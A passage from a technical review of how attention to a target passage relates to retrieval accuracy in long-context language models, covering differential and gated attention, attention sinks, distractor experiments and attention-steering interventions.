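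| Filler, second half | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Beginning and question | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Dividing by the total of 0.20 gives the target a share of 0.80 and the filler 0.10. Setting the negative part to zero before dividing gives the target 0.67 and the filler 0.25, and using absolute values gives them 0.57 and 0.36. With the first method, the filler's share could be zero if its positive and negative parts cancelled, even though both parts would still affect the head's output. A weight of −0.04 subtracts a token's content from the output rather than ignoring it.

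There is still a case for comparing the models, because a differential head rescales its output to a standard size, so only the proportions between the weights matter. In the example, the target outweighs the filler by 0.16 to 0.10 in absolute terms, whereas with the main weights alone the filler would outweigh the target by 0.50 to 0.20. The subtraction probably makes the target a larger part of the output, but 0.40 and 0.09 are not on the same scale.

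Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, looked at individual attention weights in a model they trained themselves, because the original was not public. The model's two sets of weights were similar for most tokens but less so for the 5% with the highest weights, as one would expect if the subtraction mainly cancels attention to unimportant text. But the model also gave negative weights to a substantial fraction of tokens. Outside the lowest layers, it had fewer weights near zero than an ordinary model, and its attention was more spread out.

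This is hard to reconcile with a noise share of 0.01 if that figure means the model gave almost no attention to the filler. Positive and negative weights may have cancelled in the sum, or the two differential models may have behaved differently. Reporting positive and negative weights separately would show which explanation is right.

Cang and colleagues' DINT partly solves the problem by adding back λ times the average attention that each token receives from all the tokens in the text. The weights then sum to one again, though individual weights can still be negative. Almost all of that average comes from tokens before the question, whose attention cannot depend on what the question asks. The added term is therefore unlikely to explain by itself why DINT's target share was higher, unless the needles stood out from the text regardless of the question.

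### Better retrieval or a better model?

The differential model was also better at predicting ordinary text. Ye and colleagues estimated that it needed about 65% of the parameters or training tokens of an ordinary transformer to reach the same prediction loss. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, they measured loss separately on tokens that completed a phrase seen earlier in the context and on all other tokens. The differential model's loss was 0.880 on the repeated phrases, compared with 0.898 for the ordinary transformer, and 3.247 on the rest, compared with 3.272. Because it improved on both groups, some of its gain in needle accuracy may have come from better processing elsewhere in the model.

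Kong and colleagues also found that the attention heads of their differential model duplicated each other less and that its training was more stable. Either difference could improve retrieval without increasing the share of attention on the target.

They also developed DEX, which adds a similar subtraction to a model that others have already trained. DEX subtracts a learned linear transformation *W* of the head's output from that output:

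$$o'_i = o_i - \lambda W o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - \lambda W v_j)$$

DEX's subtraction changes the value vectors, not the attention weights, although the accompanying training can change the weights too. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, DEX raised what Kong and colleagues call the "effective" attention to the answer from 0.06 to 0.19, averaged over depths. This measure has to reflect the changed values, so it is not an attention share in the usual sense. Accuracy with eight needles rose from 66.9% to 78.3%.

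The needle test compared the original Llama model with DEX, which had been trained on up to 887 million more tokens. On general language benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised the average score by 1.3 points, while DEX raised it by 4.0. Extra training alone may therefore explain part of the improvement in retrieval.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) provides a better check on general quality because it compares several close variants. Scalable-Softmax is meant to counter dilution by multiplying the logits by *c* log *N*, where each head learns its own constant *c*. The weights stay positive and sum to one, so the shares are comparable with those from ordinary softmax. The models had 162 million parameters and were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens.

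In the needle test, the model had to return a seven-digit number. Nakanishi measured the share of attention each head gave the number as the model produced the first token of its response, and recorded the highest share among the 144 heads. He ran 100 trials per model at 8,000 tokens. Trials with a higher maximum share were much more likely to succeed, though the relationship was not perfect. The ordinary model failed to retrieve the number and its maximum share was close to zero, while the Scalable-Softmax model's maximum share was consistently high.

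Removing the learned constant barely changed the training loss but lowered both the top share and retrieval accuracy. Adding another learned constant to the multiplier gave the lowest training loss of all, but lower top shares and worse retrieval than the main version. Among these variants, retrieval was more closely related to the target's share than to general prediction quality, so the link between share and accuracy is less likely to merely reflect a better model overall.

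The contrast with the ordinary model is less informative because, before the test, Nakanishi increased a setting of the position encoding fiftyfold without further training, which harmed the ordinary model even on short texts. Its near-zero share could result from that damage as well as from dilution.

One of his examples also shows the limits of measuring attention only at the first response token. Three variants gave the number more attention than the ordinary model did, but got only its first digit right.

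### Changing only the training data

Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing architectures by fine-tuning the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,000 examples from each of five datasets. The responses in their own dataset, LongCrafter, contain step-by-step reasoning and word-for-word quotations of the supporting evidence.

The LongCrafter models had near-perfect retrieval accuracy whether the relevant document was at position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 among 20 documents. The other models' accuracy fell as the document moved later, to about 40% for one Qwen model. This is a negative recency gap, the opposite of what recency bias would produce.

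The LongCrafter models also had the highest Evidence Attention Mass, the average attention from generated tokens to the evidence. Accuracy differed most at late positions, which is consistent with attention in the other models being weakest at position 20.

But the models generated different responses, and a model that quotes evidence probably attends to it while generating each word of the quotation. Suppose tokens that quote the evidence give it 0.10 of their attention and other tokens give it 0.01. The average over a 100-token response would be 0.082 if 80 of the tokens were quoting and 0.019 if 10 were. This fourfold difference would come entirely from how much each response quotes.

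Quoting may not be the full explanation, since LongFaith, one of the other datasets, also trains models to attribute their reasoning to evidence. A stricter comparison would give every model the same response and measure attention at the same tokens.

### Gated attention and the first token

Other comparisons concern attention to the beginning segment. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between zero and one, which the model computes from the reading token's vector. A head with nothing useful to add can therefore keep its output small without an attention sink. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use this gate, according to the NeurIPS version of the paper.

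In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. Qiu and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the gate. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better:

| Version | Share on first token | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.467 | – | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head and entry | 0.048 | 0.116 | 5.761 |
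| One gate value for each head | 0.073 | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 0.301 | 0.271 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.297 | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.364 | 0.335 | 5.917 |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The shared gate achieved 85% of the best version's improvement in perplexity while leaving 30% of the attention on the first token. The gate that could not fall below 0.5 achieved almost half of the improvement and hardly reduced this attention sink. Most of the benefit therefore did not require removing the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the flexibility added by a non-linear step between the value vectors and the head's final output.

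A smaller sink leaves more attention for the rest of the prompt but doesn't necessarily let more content through. Suppose a target's share is 0.08 when the sink has 0.467. If the sink falls to 0.048 and the other tokens keep their proportions, the target's share rises to 0.143. An average gate of 0.116 would then reduce the target's contribution to 0.017. The gate value in a retrieving head may be much higher than average, and later layers can amplify the head's output, so the target's actual effect could be larger or smaller than before. Comparing the two models would therefore require the gate values at the reading token as well as the shares.

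The retrieval results also depended on whether the models' context had been extended. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, models with and without the gate scored 79.8 and 79.5 at that length on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing the position encoding without more training. At 128,000 tokens, the model with the gate scored 58.8 and the model without it scored 31.7. The model without the gate also fell from 79.5 to 37.9 at 32,000 tokens. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding. On this account, the sink did little harm to retrieval in normal use, and a large share of attention on the first token would not by itself explain a retrieval failure.

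### Does a smaller sink mean less position bias?

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin measured sinks and recency gaps in the same models with a set of tests called SinkProbe. They trained four designs of about one million parameters on sequences of 96 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 768.

The two designs that learned anything about the task were an ordinary transformer and one with a gate:

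| Model and length | Share on first token | Accuracy | Recency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 96 tokens | 0.316 | 32.0% | −10.9 points |
| Gated, 96 tokens | 0.261 | 28.1% | −15.9 points |
| Ordinary, 768 tokens | 0.126 | 26.3% | +15.2 points |
| Gated, 768 tokens | 0.103 | 31.8% | +0.2 points |

At 768 tokens, the two models had similar sinks but very different gaps. Rizwan and colleagues concluded that sink share and position bias are separate problems, which may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it. A model that returned a random value from the prompt would score 25%, so neither model retrieved much. Across three training runs that differed only in their random starting points, the ordinary model's first-token share was 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. That spread is far larger than the difference between the designs.

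The paper's description of the gated model is also inconsistent. According to the text, its position profile is the steeper of the two at 768 tokens, with accuracy rising from about 22% to 50% across the context. In the breakdown by quarters, however, accuracy is nearly the same in the first quarter (35.7%) and the last (35.9%).

The small gated models did not reproduce the effect that Qiu and colleagues found, probably because their gates never learned to close. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model. The other two designs replaced most of the softmax attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. They scored about 6%, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing, so their recency gaps don't measure position bias.

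Changing the training objective had a clearer effect: the ordinary model's first-token share fell from 0.316 to 0.049 when it trained only on the final answer, instead of also predicting every symbol in the text. The three runs then varied little (0.046 to 0.051), and accuracy was about the same (33.3% compared with 32.0%). The same architecture can therefore have a large sink or almost none, depending on its training. Comparing sinks in two models reveals little about their architectures unless the researchers trained both the same way and repeated the training several times.

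### When share and accuracy rise together

Across the studies of target attention, models that give the target a larger share of their attention often retrieve better, especially among distractors. This share is therefore useful for finding models and prompts to examine more closely. The pattern also fits the hypothesis that greater attention to the target causes better answers.

The same pattern could arise in at least two other ways. Better training could improve both the match between question and target and the later layers that turn the target's content into an answer. The response could also affect the measured attention, as when a model that has learned to quote evidence attends to it while quoting. The studies of differential attention do not rule out the first explanation, and Yuan and colleagues' measurements do not rule out either. Nakanishi's variants make general model quality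 a less likely explanation, but learned changes to the logits affect every head, including those that do not retrieve.

When two models both use ordinary softmax, a researcher can test whether attention could explain a difference in their accuracy by comparing prompts on which their retrieval heads give the target similar shares of attention. Suppose the newer model is right on 90% of prompts and the older one on 70%. If they are equally accurate whenever the shares match, the newer model's higher share could explain the whole difference. If the newer model is still more accurate, something else must contribute. Equal accuracy would not prove that attention was the cause, since an easily recognized target may both attract attention and be easier to use once found.

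## Experiments that change the surrounding text

Changing only the filler, while keeping the model, the question and the target fixed, leaves fewer possible explanations for a result than comparing two models. Models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely isolates the effect of attention. Experiments on the filler can also vary the number of tokens separately from the number of passages that resemble the target, although the two usually increase together in a long prompt.

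### Neutral and competing filler at equal length

Liu hid one statement in each prompt, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended the prompt by asking for the river's code. He tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each trial compared a short prompt, which held only the target and the question, with three longer ones of equal length:

- a neutral prompt, filled with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
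- a competing prompt, filled with statements in the target's format, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns
- a masked prompt, whose filler the model could not attend to, although its tokens still counted toward the positions of the tokens after it

Each prompt's score is the probability the model gave to the correct code. The loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the short prompt's score to the longer prompt's score. A loss of 0.69 means the filler halved the probability.

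Neutral filler did almost no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens. Random numbers caused a median loss of 0.004, and accuracy with the three kinds of neutral filler was 96–99%. Competing statements in the same positions caused a median loss of 4.76, meaning the correct code became over 100 times less probable. Accuracy with competing filler was 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models were about as robust to neutral filler at up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B's accuracy fell to 91% at only 2,048 tokens.

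Liu measured the target's share of attention in the eight heads that attended to it most in the short prompts. This share averaged 0.51 to 0.77 in those prompts, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.31 with competing filler.

### How well the target's share predicted the loss

The main analysis covers 126,473 trials with prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Liu fitted a straight line to the loss, using either the logarithm of the inverse target share or the logarithm of the prompt's length. The table gives the percentage of the variance in loss that each line explained:

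| Model | Inverse target share (log) | Prompt length (log) | Slope for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

The longest of these prompts were only four times as long as the shortest, which limits how much of the variance length could explain. But a smaller set of trials at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens gave similar results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share explained 32% of the variance and length explained 2%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share explained 33% and length explained 3%.

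The slope for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.22, which means that halving the target's share made the right code about 4.7 times less probable. If the probability of the right code were proportional to the target's share, the slope would be 1.

A straight line describes this relationship only roughly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the target's share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A fall from 0.70 to 0.40 would have added almost nothing to this model's loss, while a further fall to 0.20 would have added a lot. The threshold differed in other models and probably also depends on which heads the researcher averages, so 0.35 is not a general standard for a healthy share.

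### When two statements give different codes

Liu drew the nouns in the competing statements at random, so some of those statements gave a second code for the river. These conflicts caused most of the loss:

| Model | Average loss without a conflict | Average loss with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.06 | 2.80 |
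| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 3.24 |

Accuracy was 97–100% with no conflict and 25–52% with one or more. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the loss rose from 0.03 with no conflict to 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. In a separate test, up to five statements that had the target's format but were about other nouns explained less than 0.3% of the variance in loss.

Nothing in a prompt with a conflict indicates which code is right. If one statement gives the river's code as 4821 and another as 7310, even a perfect reader can only guess. A model that picked one of the two codes at random and gave it a probability of 93%, and the other 7%, would have an average loss of about 1.37, which is what Liu measured with one conflict. Much of the loss in his experiment may therefore come from questions that had no single answer rather than from a failure to find the target.

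The target's share was still informative in these prompts. Once the share was known, the number of conflicts explained at most another 4% of the variance. The share seems to reflect which of several equally good statements the model will follow. Detecting that a model fell for a distractor it could have rejected is a different problem.

In prompts without a conflict, the target's share explained only 2–10% of the variance. The losses were small, which left little variance to explain, and many shares may have stayed above the threshold. A modest drop in the target's share is therefore not a reason to expect a different answer when the prompt has only one valid answer.

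Larger models also coped well with distractors that shared only the target's format. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, totaling about 20,000 tokens, and asked about one, for example which castle belonged to a certain character. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other 299 records were about unrelated objects, but Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7% when all 299 named other characters' castles in the same words.

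These percentages correspond to four errors in 36 answers for Claude and two in 60 for GPT-4.1. About a third of all calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, so its error rate is uncertain. GPT-4.1 cited the right record in both of its errors, which suggests it found the target and then misused it.

### The first few distractors

Gao and colleagues used questions that had one right answer even with hard filler (distractors) in the prompt. They took the questions from four public sets about Wikipedia facts. They placed the target passage among filler passages of 100 to 150 tokens, in random order, and replaced increasing shares of the easy or random filler with distractors. Prompts ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each combination of length, filler and question set had 200 questions, and a language model judged the answers.

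These are the accuracies on one of the sets, Natural Questions, at 128,000 tokens. The rest of the filler was the repeated text about grass and sky:

| Distractors in the filler | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 35.0% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 30.0% | 76.0% | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% |
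| 40% | 29.5% | 66.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 23.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% |

In these four models, between 50% and 82% of the total decline had occurred by the time distractors made up 10% of the filler. If every distractor did equal damage, only 10% of the decline would have occurred by then. The smallest model lost 20 points to the first 1% of distractors, about ten passages.

At 4,000 tokens this pattern was often missing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% with no distractors, 89.5% when distractors made up 10% of the filler, and 82.5% when they made up all of it. In a prompt that short, 10% is only about three passages, and the model may have been able to tell them from the right one.

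At least one published figure looks like an error. Qwen2.5-7B is listed as scoring 91.0% on PopQA, another of the four sets, at 128,000 tokens with random Wikipedia filler. However, it scored 74.5% at half that length, and 41.0% at 128,000 tokens when distractors made up 1% of the filler. If the 91.0% were correct, this setting would show one of the largest declines in the study.

The flat part of each curve is also hard to interpret, because the models may be able to answer some questions from training alone. In *Lost in the Middle*, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of similar questions correctly without any passages. A model that can no longer find the target could therefore still score fairly high, and adding more distractors would not lower its score further.

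### Measured logit margins

To explain the steep initial decline, Gao and colleagues measured logit margins in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 50 questions per setting to choose retrieval heads and the other 150 to measure them. The target's attention logit was about 7 to 10 higher than the easy filler's, but only 2 to 3 higher than the distractors'.

The average difference between the two margins was 5.83, so a distractor token received roughly $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times the weight of a neutral token. When distractors made up a tenth of the filler, they received about 97% of the filler's attention. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar average difference of 6.52.

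The difference was largest when distractors were rare, falling from 8.0 when they made up 1% of the filler to 4.1 at 90%. Each of the first distractors added therefore took more attention, relative to the text it replaced, than each one added later. This made the target's share fall even more steeply at first than it would have if the difference had stayed constant.

Gao and colleagues also proved that the target's share falls steeply at first and then levels off as the proportion of distractors rises. Their formula multiplies the amount of filler by its weight per token but does not divide by the target's own length, as the full share formula does. This makes the predicted shares far too low. With a target of 120 tokens, 128,000 tokens of filler, and margins of 8 for neutral text and 2.5 for distractors, the two versions give these shares, ignoring the sink and the question:

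| Distractors in the filler | Formula as published | Divided by target length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.023 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.0009 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The proof of the curve's shape still holds, because the division changes only the constants in the formula. The correction matters to anyone comparing a predicted share with a measured one.

The argument from margins to accuracy has some gaps. The margins are differences between average logits, and the few tokens with the highest logits can take much more attention than an average suggests. The heads were also chosen for having the highest raw logits for the target. Adding a constant to all of a reading token's logits in a head leaves its attention weights unchanged, so a head can have a high logit for the target without preferring it to other text. The wide margins over neutral text suggest that the chosen heads did prefer the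 target, but other heads may have given it larger shares of their attention.

The study also did not check whether the target's share of attention was lower on the individual prompts that the model answered wrong. Its evidence is that two curves have the same shape. Liu made the comparison for individual prompts but found the relationship mostly where statements conflicted, so neither experiment fully covers distractors that a model could have rejected.

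Gao and colleagues tried to correct the problem by dividing the attention logits of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9 before the softmax, which widens every margin by 11% and should raise the target's share of attention. Accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors. They suggest that the rest of the model had adapted during training to the original distribution of attention weights. Rescaling the logits throughout a model also affects heads with other functions, so more attention to the target might still help.

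### What removing distractors changes

A filter that removes distractors also shortens the prompt, and either change could improve the answer. In *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026), for example, selecting passages using the model's own internal vectors raised accuracy from 1.0% to 24.83% on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the target share no keywords. The full prompts had 128,000 tokens, but the model answered from a small selection of passages, so it had to process both fewer distractors and far less text.

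Gao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of removing distractors from the effect of shortening the prompt. They cut prompts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two series. The first started with filler that was 80% distractors, and they removed only distractors. The second started with filler that was 20% distractors, and they removed only random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose about equally in both series as the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens. It differed clearly only at 27,000 tokens, where distractors made up 3% of the filler in the first series and 97% in the second. The researchers concluded that partial filtering helps mainly because it shortens the prompt.

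Competition for attention alone does not easily explain this. In the series where random passages were removed, accuracy rose even though the amount of distracting text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. If random passages drew as little attention as the text about grass and sky, removing them would hardly have changed the target's share. They may have drawn more attention than that, or the length of the prompt may have hurt the models in some other way.

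The published accuracies allow a more direct check, because two of the settings contain the same amount of distracting text. One is a prompt of 32,000 tokens with filler that is 80% distractors, and the other is a prompt of 128,000 tokens with filler that is 20% distractors. The table compares these two settings and a third with more distractors at the longer length. In all three, the rest of the filler is the text about grass and sky. The figures are averages over the four question sets.

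| Model | 26,000 tokens of distractors, 6,000 neutral | 26,000 of distractors, 102,000 neutral | 102,000 of distractors, 26,000 neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.1% | 30.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 69.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 83.6% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The second setting differs from the first only by the addition of neutral text. With this text added, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by almost 19 points, Llama-3.1-8B's by about 6 and Qwen3-Next-80B's by about 1, while the smallest model's score rose for no obvious reason. Replacing most of the neutral text with distractors, at the same length, lowered each model's score by 3 to 7 points. Each average covers 800 questions, so chance could explain differences of up to about four points.

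Even the least distracting filler can therefore substantially reduce some models' performance. The comparison also starts from prompts with about 200 distracting passages, so all three settings include the first few distractors, which do the most damage.

### Does length hurt without any distraction?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Liu's. They split ordinary test problems into the question and the facts needed to answer it, then inserted filler, which was either essays by Paul Graham, blank space, or masked text that the model could not attend to.

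These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30,000 tokens of filler. Each change is in percentage points, relative to the same problems without filler:

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between facts and question | Blank space between them | Blank space before both | Masked filler between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
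| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

To rule out failed retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the model in separate runs to copy out the facts and the question. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, it did this without error for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions. But a model that copies a text attends to it again for every word it writes, whereas in the MMLU test it had to give the number of the correct option immediately. The model could therefore retrieve the facts when copying, but may still have retrieved them poorly when answering.

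The masked condition is the most striking because the model cannot attend to masked tokens, so neither distraction nor dilution can explain a decline there. Du and colleagues concluded that input length is harmful in itself.

Liu objects that masking creates a situation that never occurred in training. Suppose the facts end at position 100 and the question starts at position 30,100. In ordinary text, the model can attend to the tokens between those positions. With masking, the distance remains but the model can't attend to anything within it, and the position encoding may handle such a gap badly.

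His own retrieval test supports this. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 48–54% when he masked neutral filler and 96–99% when he left it visible. If length were the cause, the visible filler should have done at least as much harm. Masking caused a loss of only 0.1 to 0.4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the effect was not universal.

The table above also partly supports the objection. On the mathematics and programming tasks, Llama-3.1-8B did worse when the filler was masked than when the model could attend to the essays. But masked filler harmed Mistral-7B, the other open model that Du and colleagues tested, less than essays did on all four tasks.

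Blank space has a similar weakness, since long runs of it are rare in ordinary text. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU questions with and without 4,096 tokens of filler. The model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with blank space. Du and colleagues' best evidence against an effect of distance comes from putting blank space before the facts, because the facts stay next to the question. This evidence would be more convincing if the filler were ordinary text.

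Putting the three studies side by side shows how much the cost of length depends on the task, the model and the filler:

| Task | Model | Filler | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a code (Liu) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Neutral text, 32,000 tokens | Still 96–99% |
| Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | Grass and sky, from 4,000 to 128,000 | −20.5 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | −2.0 |
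| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | −16.5 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-Next-80B | Same | −1.5 |
| HotpotQA, which requires combining facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | −16.5 |
| MMLU (Liu) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Neutral text, 4,096 | −1.6 |
| MMLU (Du and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Blank space, 30,000 | −20.2 |
| MMLU (Du and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Blank space, 30,000 | −1.0 |

Length barely reduced performance when the model had to copy a code from a statement that used the same words as the question. It hurt Llama-3.1-8B's performance slightly on questions about a single fact but considerably on questions that required combining facts. The conclusions of Liu and of Du and colleagues are therefore partly compatible, since Liu studied simple retrieval and Du and colleagues mostly studied reasoning. Liu leaves open that length may harm reasoning, and his MMLU test with visible neutral text went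 only up to 4,096 tokens.

Larger models mostly lost less, though not in strict order of size. Qwen3-Next-80B also has the gated attention described earlier, so its robustness may not come from size alone. Among the commercial models that Du and colleagues tested with 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points across tasks, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points and gained 6 on mathematics. Their figures for Claude are hard to use. Its MMLU score fell to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a problem with how its answers were formatted. Its results on two quite different tasks are also identical to the decimal, probably because of a copying error.

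### Confirming distraction by swapping text

If the target's share of attention falls and the distractors' share rises while the prompt's length stays the same, the most likely explanation is that the distractors match the question well enough to draw attention away from the target. Replacing the distractors with neutral text of the same length would test this. If the explanation is right, the target's share should recover, and the answer should often improve.

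In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) carried out the text swap but did not measure attention. They gave two small models 20 short excerpts from Wikipedia passages, and one excerpt contained the answer. At first the other 19 were the top results of a keyword search. They then replaced 15 of these with excerpts that ranked far lower in the results, which kept the number of excerpts the same and the total length nearly the same.

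| Model | Only the right excerpt | With 19 strong distractors | With 4 strong distractors and 15 weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

When only exact matches with the reference answer counted, the swap restored 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen had lost, although Qwen's improvement could be due to chance. When the response only had to contain the answer, Phi-2 gained 7 points and Qwen gained 9, and both gains were statistically significant.

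Four strong distractors remained after the swap, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a few can cause much of the harm. The weak excerpts were also real text, so they may have distracted the model a little. When Repantis and colleagues lengthened the excerpts from 50 to 80 words, Qwen's gain in exact answers disappeared, so the size of the effect depends on how much of each passage the model receives.

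Adding attention to such a test takes four steps:

1. Run the original prompt and record the shares of the target, each distractor and the sink, in retrieval heads chosen on other prompts.
2. Replace the distractor with neutral text that has the same format and the same number of tokens, and leave everything else where it was.
3. Run the new prompt, and compare both the shares and the answer.
4. As a control, replace an equally long piece of neutral filler with different neutral filler, to see how much the shares and answers change anyway.

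The softmax formula predicts how much the target's share of attention will recover when other text replaces the distractor. Suppose a head gives 0.15 to the target and 0.35 to the distractor. If the new text gets almost no attention and no other logit changes, the target's share rises to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23. A much larger recovery would mean that the distractor had also lowered the target's logit relative to the rest of the prompt. This could happen if an earlier layer had mixed some of the distractor's content into the representations of the question's tokens.

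The share and the answer need not change together:

| Target's share after the swap | Answer after the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Becomes right | The distractor caused the error, probably by taking attention |
| Rises | Stays wrong | The share is still too low, or later layers misuse the target |
| Hardly changes | Becomes right | The distractor did its damage through other heads or tokens |
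| Hardly changes | Stays wrong | The distractor was not the main problem |

Even when the share of attention recovers and the answer becomes correct, attention is only the probable cause. The swap removes the distractor's content as well as the attention it drew, and a model can't repeat a wrong answer that is no longer in the prompt. To separate these two effects, a researcher would have to leave the distractor in place and change how much attention it receives.

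## Experiments that change the attention itself

Researchers can also change the attention weights while the model runs, without changing the prompt. If the answer changes, attention influenced it. A correlation between attention shares and accuracy cannot establish that influence.

### How researchers change the weights

Researchers can block attention between two tokens by setting their attention logit to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. Softmax then redistributes the weight among the remaining tokens (*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, 2026), so blocking every token except the target gives the target all the weight. Some researchers instead set weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged and shrinks the head's output.

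A gentler method is to add a number δ to the target's logits. This multiplies the target's weight relative to other text by $e^\delta$, so a share of *A* becomes

$$A' = \frac{A\,e^{\delta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{\delta}}$$

The table applies these methods to one head with invented shares:

| Change | Sink | Target | Distractor | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Block the distractor | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.40 |
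| Keep only the target, before softmax | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only the target, after softmax | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 2 to the target's logits | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Blocking the distractor hardly increases attention to the target here, because most of the freed weight goes to the sink and other text. The head's output also feeds into later layers, so blocking changes their logits too.

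Unlike these methods, steering does not require the researcher to mark the target. It adds a fixed vector to the queries or keys of selected heads, and the model's own matching of queries to keys determines where the attention goes.

### Moving attention to the relevant document

Zhu and colleagues did this with the 20-document questions described earlier. They selected the heads of Llama-3.2-3B that gave the relevant document the largest average share of attention, which they call contextual heads, and raised that share to a power τ. With τ = 0.1, a share of 0.209 becomes 0.86, while a very large τ brings it close to zero. The remaining attention is divided among the rest of the text in the same proportions as before.

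| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, attention unchanged | 59.0% |
| More attention to the relevant document in 20 heads | 91.6% |
| Less attention to it in the same heads | 32.0% |
| Only the relevant document in the prompt | 84.7% |
| Only the 19 irrelevant documents in the prompt | 27.6% |

Reducing attention in 20 of the model's 672 heads was almost as harmful as deleting the document. Increasing it corrected most of the errors, so in those cases the later layers could use the document's content once it reached them. When Zhu and colleagues increased attention in fewer than 20 randomly chosen heads, accuracy rose by less than 0.3 points.

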